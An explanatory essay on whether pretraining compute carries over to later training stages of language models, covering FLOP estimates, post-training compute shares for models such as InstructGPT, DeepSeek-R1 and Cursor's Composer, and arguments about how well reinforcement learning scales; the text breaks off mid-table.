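# Whether the compute requirements of AI carry over when new training methods build on pretrained models

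## What it means for compute requirements to carry over or start again

Training compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one addition or one multiplication is one FLOP. Bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so forecasters often predict when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much training compute it would need and when a developer will have that much.

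A forecast like this has to assume either that the compute used under an old training method remains part of what a new method requires, or that the count starts again from zero. Since about 2022, developers of large language models have mostly built new methods on old ones. They train a network to predict text, which takes the most compute, and then train the same network further, for instance to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. In some earlier changes of method, engineers discarded the old models, as they did when machine translation and speech recognition switched to neural networks.

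Whether compute requirements carry over can change a forecast by years. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years and a thousandfold increase about 4.3. If training runs grew only as fast as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which grows 2.5-fold a year, the same increases would take about 2.5 and 7.5 years. A forecaster who wrongly includes or omits a factor of a thousand in the requirement is therefore off by at least four years at either rate.

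### Counting the operations

The usual rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token. D counts a document's tokens twice if the model processes the document twice (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

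A recent open model gives a worked figure. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models, the largest with about 376 billion parameters. That one is a "mixture of experts": it sends each token through only a small part of the network, about 23.59 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of AI models, counts only the active parameters in such cases. The K2 Team pretrained the model on 15.1 trillion tokens, so

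6 × (23.59 × 10⁹) × (15.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Plugging in all 376 billion parameters would have given a figure sixteen times too high.

The 6ND rule leaves out the compute used to relate tokens to one another, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues treat that compute as minor when the network's width is greater than a twelfth of the text length. The K2 flagship has a width of 6,144 and is pretrained on stretches of 8,192 tokens, a twelfth of which is 683, so the estimate is fine. The team later trains it on stretches of 512,000 tokens, a twelfth of which is about 43,000, and at that length 6ND substantially underestimates the compute used.

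### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network starts from random parameters and learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but can use almost none of it when instructed, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning.

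Post-training is everything done to the base model afterwards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3. The first step was instruction tuning, in which contractors wrote examples of good responses and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The next two steps are together called preference training. Contractors ranked competing outputs from the model, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 toward outputs that the reward model scored higher. On prompts like those of OpenAI's customers, people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training.

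Reinforcement learning for reasoning scores a model's answers by whether they are correct, rather than by a judgement of taste. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had its model write sixteen attempts at each problem. A program checked the final answers, and training made the model favour attempts that scored above the average of the sixteen. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

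The 6ND rule needs an adjustment here because the model generates its own training material. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N for the forward pass that generates the attempts, 2N for a forward pass by a reference model (a comparison copy that keeps the trained model from drifting too far), and 6N for ordinary training, for a total of about 10N per token generated.

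In *K2-Horizon*, as in most current projects, each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint (its saved parameters), and pretraining accounts for most of the compute.

### Four outcomes for the old requirement

The compute behind a new model has two parts:

total = inherited + added

Inherited compute is the compute used for earlier models whose parameters or outputs the new model uses, and added compute is the compute used for the new stage itself. Suppose developers have used 100 units of compute on pretraining, and someone then develops a new training method.

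The simplest possibility is that the old requirement stays and the new one is added to it. The new stage works only on a finished base model and needs 20 units of its own, so the total is 100 + 20 = 120.

Pretraining might instead make each unit of compute added in the new stage more effective, and more so when the base model is better. Suppose, as a toy rule, that a model reaches the target once inherited compute times added compute equals 2,000. With 100 units inherited, the new stage needs 20, and the total is again 120. With 10 inherited, it needs 200, and the total is 210. With none inherited, no amount of added compute is enough. The smallest total that reaches the target is about 89 units, split evenly between pretraining and the new stage. So pretraining can be indispensable even though the 100 units developers used for it are more than the target required.

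A requirement can also carry over in part. This can happen when the new method uses a different kind of network that can take in some of the old parameters, or a fresh network that learns from text the old model wrote. If this saves the new model 30 units of work and 50 remain, the requirement is 30 + 50 = 80, even though the developers used 150 in total, including the old model's training. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from Atari games. When a newer agent started from an older agent of a different design, it needed 50 million frames of play to nearly match what it reached in 100 million frames from scratch. The older agent had itself trained on about 200 million frames, four times the roughly 50 million it saved, though frames are not a measure of FLOP.

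The last case is a reset, in which the new method uses nothing that the old compute produced. The inherited part is zero, so the total is whatever compute the new method uses. That might be 5 units or 500, so a reset doesn't necessarily mean a small total, although people tend to take the word that way.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that starting again would take little compute. In *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, Byrnes argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for human-level general intelligence. He expects a brain-like successor to start from random parameters and need a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card supplies. Byrnes presents this as a guess based on opinions about what the brain computes, and leaves its defence to other writing. If the guess is right,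 a compute forecast can't predict when the new method will arrive, because the hardware is already on sale and only the idea is missing. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a new paradigm could build on language models even if they are not sufficient by themselves. In that case, the compute requirements would partly carry over, and the new method's arrival would depend on progress in language models.

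### History, necessity and accounting

Arguments about inherited compute often conflate whether developers built a new method on a pretrained model, whether the method could have worked without one, and whether the earlier compute should count toward the total. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, shows that the compute used to develop a system can far exceed the compute needed to train it. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent for ten months while its design and the game itself kept changing. They transferred the old parameters into a modified network more than twenty times, an operation they called surgery. The whole run used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. The team then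 trained a new agent from scratch with the finished design. It became at least as strong using about 20% of the resources, so treating the original run's compute as the requirement would have overstated it about fivefold.

The surgeries still made sense because changes came roughly every two weeks, and a full retraining after each one would have taken too long and cost too much. The team moved to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match, which was possible only by continuing from the existing agent. Reuse was necessary to meet the schedule, but the agent's skill did not depend on it.

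Something similar happened with the board game Go. Early versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a version that skipped this step and started from random play. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This is good evidence that a training stage can be unnecessary even when every successful system has started with it, but it is weak evidence about language, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

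DeepSeek's work shows that a new training method can need one inherited stage and not another. Developers had usually done instruction tuning before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped it and applied reasoning reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The AIME score climbed to 77.9% in this run, so instruction tuning was not needed for the score. However, the resulting model mixed languages and its answers were hard to read. For the version meant for wider use, DeepSeek brought back instruction tuning with a few thousand written demonstrations, which helped make the answers readable. The experiment did not test whether pretraining was needed, because DeepSeek always started from a pretrained base model.

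Whether to count the earlier compute is partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI includes the pretraining of a base model in the training compute of a model that uses it, and records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. This suits someone who wants to know the total compute needed to produce such a model. For a company deciding what to buy next year, the earlier compute may not matter at all.

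### Who still has to pay

A sunk cost is money that has already been spent and cannot be recovered, so it should not affect the next decision. For a developer that owns a suitable base model, the cost of pretraining is sunk, and trying a new stage takes only the additional compute, which is 20 units rather than 120 in the first example above. Bengio and colleagues note that developers often keep large models up to date through further fine-tuning, which avoids repeating pretraining.

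A newcomer that develops a leading system from scratch must pay the full cost, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars. It can avoid this by starting from a model whose owner has published the parameters. The K2 Team released its models under a licence that lets anyone build on them, along with checkpoints from every stage of training. A newcomer can download the 758-gigabyte flagship, which others have already pretrained with about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the best open model may be weaker than the models leading companies keep private. If pretraining multiplies the return on later stages, the newcomer needs more compute in those stages to make up for the weaker model.

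Compute already spent on pretraining also helps less when a method needs a larger base model than anyone has. Suppose the method needs 1,000 units of pretraining and a developer has a 100-unit model. The developer will usually have to spend the full 1,000 units rather than the missing 900, because pretraining a larger model normally starts again from random parameters. The K2 Team started from random parameters even though it already had an earlier base model, K2-V2. A forecast can therefore count pretraining as already done only up to the size of existing models.

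### What can outlast a change of method

Past spending leaves behind data, chips, data centres and know-how as well as parameters. All of these can carry over to a new training method, and starting again with one does not necessarily mean starting again with the others.

Parameters are the hardest of these to carry over, since they fit a particular network. Data is easier to reuse. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2 pretraining corpus are synthetic, and the team has released the corpus, so a network of a completely different design could learn from it. The corpus might be useless for a method that learned only by acting in the world.

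Chips and data centres matter most for when advanced AI might arrive. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues against the view that advanced AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but by Alexander's account most of that time went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". A laboratory with a promising new method could use its existing machines. This argument is strong if the new method runs well on them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay wondered whether a design far enough from deep learning would need a new type of hardware. If it did, some of the construction would have to be repeated, and Epoch AI estimates that building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years.

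Know-how is the hardest to quantify, though developing it also took compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute that researchers had used to develop them. A 6ND estimate for either model leaves out all of that compute. The low-compute retraining of OpenAI Five relied on similar know-how. The new agent inherited no parameters but used a design that its developers had spent ten months getting right.

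## What developers have spent on added training stages, and what it bought

In 2022, the stages after pretraining used very little compute by comparison. Ouyang and colleagues reported their compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 model had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Turning it into InstructGPT took 4.9 for instruction tuning and 60 for the reinforcement learning that followed, a total of 64.9, or about 1.8% of the pretraining compute.

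Four years later, the coding company Cursor reported a model whose added training used more than five times as much compute as the pretraining it built on. A forecaster who counted only pretraining could safely ignore InstructGPT's 1.8%, but would miss most of the compute behind Cursor's model.

### From a few percent to parity

Reinforcement learning for reasoning first pushed the ratio up. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that this stage of DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, generated some 2 trillion tokens and cost around $1 million. That is about 20% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, the base model. DeepSeek's later figures suggest a lower share of roughly 5%, with 147,000 chip-hours for R1, including the experimental run that skipped instruction tuning, against about 2.8 million for V3. Chips generating text usually do fewer operations per hour than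 chips in ordinary training, so converting chip-hours to FLOP would probably not raise the share to 20%.

Two other developers published enough to estimate the compute used in their reinforcement learning stages. Nvidia spent 140,000 chip-hours on reasoning reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI converts to about 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from which the model descends. Microsoft's stage for Phi-4-reasoning lasted 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. If each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, the model generated about 460 million tokens, and the stage used less than 0.01% of the compute used to train its base model.

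Both models score well after brief reinforcement learning, which could be brief because another company had already done a longer run. Nvidia had first trained its model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had used solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. The compute used to train those teachers is inherited compute too, so the short runs don't show that reasoning takes little compute.

OpenAI has never published absolute training compute figures for o1, the model that made reasoning training famous in 2024, or for o3, which followed four months later. It did show a chart on which o3 used ten times the compute of o1. Epoch AI thinks the chart counts only reasoning training, because it includes an early version of o1 that scored about 25% on the AIME mathematics competition with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model would be very unlikely to reach that score if so little compute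 had to cover pretraining too. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's reasoning models up to o3 took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were built on. If that holds for o3, then o1's reasoning training, which used a tenth as much compute, added less than about 2%.

A ratio this low leaves a lot of room to grow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that companies were racing to raise the figure to hundreds of millions and beyond. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, a stage that starts at 1% of the size of pretraining catches up with it in about ten months.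 After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute.

xAI seems to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining on Grok 4, according to a chart from the model's July 2025 launch that Toby Ord reproduces in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimate in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that post-training used around 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen models, and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Among well-regarded models of about the same period, the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute ranged from under 0.01% to about 100%, so forecasters have no standard percentage for post-training that they can add to a pretraining figure.

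### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents and its own line of coding models, called Composer. The company had many users but little compute. Kourabi and Patel point out that user data lets a company in this position post-train a competitive model without a large laboratory's resources.

Cursor released the first Composer in late 2025 and then scaled up its reinforcement learning by more than 20 times for Composer 1.5. According to the web agency Digital Applied, Cursor did this on the same pretrained model, and the post-training used more compute than the pretraining had. This implies little about how much compute Cursor used in absolute terms, because a small base model takes much less compute to pretrain than a large one.

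For Composer 2, in March 2026, Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. After others had reported that it was the base, Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor had compared candidate bases on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their programming knowledge and how well they tracked a program's state.

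Cursor continued pretraining Kimi on a mix made up mostly of code before training it with reinforcement learning in realistic editing sessions. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush explains that lowering the pretraining loss (the error in predicting the next token) reliably made the model better after reinforcement learning. Cursor therefore used part of its added compute for pretraining, the older method.

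The compute Cursor added to Kimi is less certain for Composer 2 than for its successor, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi checkpoint. Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026), a secondhand news item, attributes about three quarters of Composer 2's total compute to Cursor's own training stages, a ratio of three to one over Kimi's share. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and reinforcement learning and the rest to Kimi K2 and K2.5, a ratio of about 5.7 to one (85 ÷ 15). The 85% includes continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, and Cursor does not give separate figures.

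Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share a base, so the difference between them comes from the added stages. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, up from 61.7% for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests the repair of real software in several programming languages, the score rose from 73.7% to 79.8%. If both compute shares are right, Cursor used about 1.9 times as much compute for its own training on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2. It also changed its methods and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so the gains can't all be attributed to compute.

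Cursor also announced in its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using ten times the total compute. At a conference in June 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the model had 1.5 trillion parameters and trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026). He said it was meant for general use, not only programming, and would come out within weeks.

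Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as SpaceXAI's smartest model yet, trained alongside Cursor. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes pretraining a new mixture-of-experts model, training it further on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, and then using reinforcement learning on problems that even leading models fail. This is almost certainly the model that Cursor had announced, since the partner, timing and fresh pretraining all match. Its launch posts give no compute figure, so the tenfold increase is known only as a plan.

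SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6 (Cursor, 2026). On 30 November the editor became Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026). Composer 2.5 is still on sale as the cheaper option, and Cursor promised more models of that size in *Introducing Grok 4.5*. So the company still uses the Kimi base at the lower end of its range but has replaced it with a new base at the top.

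| Model | Added ÷ inherited compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.8% | Ouyang and colleagues' own figures |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% to 20% | DeepSeek's chip-hours; Epoch AI's FLOP estimate |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1%, teacher not counted | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's chip-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01%, teacher not counted | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's training details |
| o3 | probably under 20% | Epoch AI's guess |
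| Grok 4 | about 100% | Ord's reading of xAI's chart |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | Digital Applied, secondhand |
| Composer 2 | about 300% | Doolpa, secondhand |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | Cursor's own figure |

### How long a base model lasts

The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute can rise because a developer adds more post-training, or because it keeps using an old base model while everything else grows. GPT-4o's base model may be the best example of one that has stayed in use. Kourabi and Patel report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use it, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months.

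Other evidence supports part of this. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4o is the most likely base for o1, but considers it very possible that o3 came from GPT-4.1. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis of GPT-5 concluding that OpenAI had scaled up post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, its largest at the time. All of this makes it likely that OpenAI did not do a bigger pretraining run for GPT-5. It does not establish that GPT-5 shares GPT-4o's base, because a newly pretrained model of about the same size would fit the evidence equally well.

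OpenAI released a large base model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, but it was a disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. The next step on the old trend would have been a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. He estimates that this needed at least 200,000 chips for months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. Reasoning training offered similar gains for a tiny fraction of the compute, so OpenAI kept to a modest base model and trained it further.

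You expected that no developer would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. Developers have already replaced older pretrained networks using smaller runs. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained significantly from larger pretraining in the meantime. Grok 4.5 and the K2 Team's flagship began from newly pretrained networks in 2026.

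When a developer replaces its base model with a larger one, it pays for all of pretraining again, because the new network normally starts from random parameters. It also loses the results of added stages such as reasoning training, because reinforcement learning changes the same parameters that pretraining does.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a base model, then builds three models on it with separate added stages of 2, 20 and 60 units, the last of which is reasoning training. The total is 182 units because the base is pretrained only once. The developer then uses 1,000 units to pretrain a new base and has to repeat the reasoning training on it. If the new base has three times as many active parameters, each token takes three times the compute, so the same 60-unit stage now takes 180 units.

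Developers can more easily reuse the problems and the software that grades the answers. Kourabi and Patel describe a market in practice environments for AI agents, such as mock shopping or delivery websites that sell for about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A developer pays for an environment once, uses it for every later model, and also trains new models on the records of old runs. This reuse saves mostly labour and makes the second round of reinforcement learning quicker to set up than the first.

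This means that in a forecast, the inherited compute requirement stays flat while a base model is in use, then rises by the full amount needed to train the next one. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, or about elevenfold over 18 months. At that rate, a base model that used all of a developer's training compute at the start of those 18 months would equal only 9% of the total at the end, even if every later model still depended on it completely. A small inherited share is therefore poor evidence that pretraining has stopped mattering.

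### What the added compute bought

Reasoning training produced large gains relative to the compute it used. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level multiple-choice science questions, and o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from high-school competitions, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably added less than 10% to GPT-4o's pretraining compute to get these gains, and that the same amount of further pretraining would have made hardly any difference.

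To compare such gains with pretraining, Epoch AI calculates a "compute-equivalent gain". It first takes a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates their pretraining compute to their scores on a benchmark. It then takes the reasoning model's score and reads off the curve how much pretraining an ordinary model would need to match it. Finally, it divides this by the pretraining compute of the ordinary model it started with:

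compute-equivalent gain = pretraining compute needed to match the reasoning model ÷ pretraining compute of its base

GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Comparisons using other pairs of OpenAI models and mathematics tests give multiples of the same order of magnitude. So does the comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where estimates range from 1 to 100 and are centred near 10. Epoch AI thinks these gains are plausibly larger, on these benchmarks, than those from the transformer.

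The measured gain depends on the benchmark, because reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer. About a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models to compare showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken, and OpenAI reportedly found minimal gains in personal writing. On such tasks, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.

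The pairs also involve guesswork. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain that o1 came from GPT-4o, and Epoch AI assumes that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 plus reasoning training because Anthropic called it an "upgraded version". The curves are based on few models, some of which may have seen the test questions in training. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, but still takes them as fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement.

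Even if reasoning training improves GPT-4o as much as ten times the pretraining would, it doesn't follow that a tenth of the pretraining plus reasoning training would have matched GPT-4o. The calculation starts from GPT-4o and shows how much larger an ordinary model would have to be to match the reasoning-trained version. The data don't include a much smaller GPT-4o with and without reasoning training. A tenth would be enough if the gain were tenfold for a base model of any size, but if the gain shrinks as the base gets weaker, the saving is smaller and may vanish below some size. Epoch AI itself writes that reasoning training relies on a strong pretrained base to be effective.

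More results like these would do little to show whether pretraining is indispensable or merely saves compute, since either could produce the same budgets and scores. Every model in the table above began from a pretrained network, so there are no scores for a language model with reasoning training and little or no inherited compute. The base models also aren't a random sample, because developers choose ones they expect to respond well, as Cursor did. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires deliberately varying the base model while holding the added stage fixed.

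### Better training or longer thinking

A reasoning model also writes far more before it answers. This takes compute each time the model is used ("inference" compute), which training budgets don't include. Ord, at the University of Oxford, argues that most of the improvement comes from this inference compute.

Ord's main example is the same pair of Claude models. When he plots their scores against the number of tokens they write, Claude 3.7 is only slightly better than Claude 3.5 at equal length. Most of the gain appears when Claude 3.7 uses about 30 times as many tokens, which Claude 3.5 could not have used well. Epoch AI had attributed the gain about equally to training and longer thinking, using the same data. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions. Epoch AI measured the effect of training by switching off Claude 3.7's extended thinking, but even then the model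 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Ord counts those extra tokens as thinking.

Ord's other claim is that reinforcement learning scales badly. OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of its AIME score, one against training compute and one against inference compute. On both, the score rises in roughly a straight line as compute multiplies:

score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

A hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, or about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, or about 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining 60 points through training alone would take 3.6 tenfold increases (60 ÷ 16.5), which Ord rounds up to four. Reinforcement learning would therefore have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference.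 The later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

Ord compares this with pretraining, which grew about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. By Ord's rule, matching that gain would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it combines rough estimates from different settings, and one of the earlier studies was about board games.

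The poor returns from reinforcement learning mattered little while it was a small share of training compute. Ord gives an illustration in which o1's total training used 1.01 times the compute of its pretraining and o3's used 1.1 times, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the total by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as with Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, or 5.5 times as much. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had increased reinforcement learning something like a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips behind Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, then running them on five years of the world's electricity. He expected a further 10- or 100-fold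 increase to bring one or two more jumps, after which gains would no longer come for relatively little compute.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It objected that his 10,000 figure rests on slopes read off a few points on a company's charts, without absolute numbers. It also argued that the slope can change. In one study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scale, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. Because the slope is in an exponent, doubling it would turn the four tenfold increases into two and reduce Ord's figure from 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's reinforcement learning efficient when it was such a small part of the total cost.

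The reply is right about how fragile the number is, but it does less to weaken the argument about compute, which is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the slope. Once the added stage takes up nearly all of the compute budget, each further tenfold increase in that stage raises total compute nearly tenfold.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of using the models falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year, but warns that benchmarks overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later.

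Part of the compute that a given ability requires has moved from training to use. A forecast that counts only the compute inherited from the pretrained model and the compute added by later training will leave this part out. It can then predict an ability too early if the first model to have it needs very long reasoning to use it. By Epoch AI's figures, the ability would usually become affordable a year or two later.

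With SpaceXAI's chips available, Cursor chose a new, larger base for its next model instead of continuing to train Kimi, the base of Composer 2.5. If Composer 2.5 took 100 units of training compute in total, Kimi accounted for 15 and Cursor's added training for 85. Cursor planned to use 1,000 units for the next model. If it had kept Kimi, it could have spent the other 985 on its own added training, more than eleven times as much as before. Cursor also wanted a general model, which Kimi might not have become with more coding practice, but its choice is what one would expect from a developer that thinks a larger base is worth more than another tenfold increase in post-training.

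## Why reinforcement learning on language needs a pretrained start

Every reasoning model whose budget is known began as a pretrained network. This might only be habit, since a developer with a good base model has little reason to start from random parameters. But there is also a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning on language would make no progress without pretraining, because an untrained model almost never produces anything worth rewarding and each reward carries very little information.

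### The odds of a first success

Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so some attempt has to succeed first. If all sixteen of DeepSeek-R1's attempts at a problem fail, none scores above the average for training to favour. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that the gradients (the calculated changes to the parameters) are then zero, so the model stays unchanged.

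Suppose a problem has one correct answer, which is five tokens long. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens picks more or less at random, so its chance of success is

(1 ÷ 50,000)⁵ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻²⁴,

or about three hits in 10²⁴ tries. A model with a billion parameters would need around 3 × 10³³ FLOP of text generation for one hit on average. That is more than a billion times the pretraining compute of the K2 flagship. If a million different wordings counted as correct, the figure would still be over a thousand times K2's.

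A base model that gets the answer 1% of the time has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁴) of at least one success in 64 tries.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a general version of this. They measure how well a base model "covers" good responses with a coefficient:

C = the largest value of (the ideal model's probability of a response ÷ the base model's probability of it)

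If the ideal model always gives the five-token answer, C is 100 for the 1% base model and about 3 × 10²³ for the untrained one. Any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs samples at least in proportion to C, unless training keeps the model close to its starting point, in which case the minimum can be smaller. The number of scored answers doesn't have to grow with C, but an algorithm that learned from only a few would still need a huge amount of compute to work out which answers to submit. The proof covers a simplified model, roughly one in which only the last layer learns.

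An untrained model is far more likely to succeed if rewards come in steps. If a checker confirmed each correct token before the model moved on to the next, the model would need about 50,000 tries for each of the five tokens, or 250,000 in total. Easy problems can serve the same purpose. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task that involves following a path through a graph. They proved that rewarding only the final answer can teach a transformer to work step by step, provided that enough of the training problems need only a few steps; without those easy problems, learning becomes infeasible.

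A model could conceivably get its first success without pretraining. But for ordinary prose, a checker that confirms each next token needs a copy of the text, and with that copy it is much quicker to show the model the right token, as next-token prediction does, than to let it guess.

### One bit per attempt

The second argument is about information, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, compares how many bits a model can receive from each kind of training. In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token at every step, which is worth up to about 16 bits at first. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most of the text, so Ord estimates that each token is worth only about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward is worth at most one bit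 for an entire attempt.

DeepSeek-R1's first version wrote about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem. Reading 12,000 tokens of text late in pretraining would give a model about 36,000 bits, against one bit at most from the attempt. Even that one bit requires the model to succeed half the time. With a pass rate of p, the expected information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a pass rate of 1%, a pass-or-fail score provides an average of 0.08 bits of information, while pretraining on text as long as the model's attempt offers about 450,000 times as much. For agents that work through a million tokens before receiving a score, Ord estimates the ratio at around a million, even with a well-chosen pass rate.

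The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that low pass rates hurt reinforcement learning in exactly the range where supervised learning does best. The formulas give these values for a one-token answer:

| Model's chance of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
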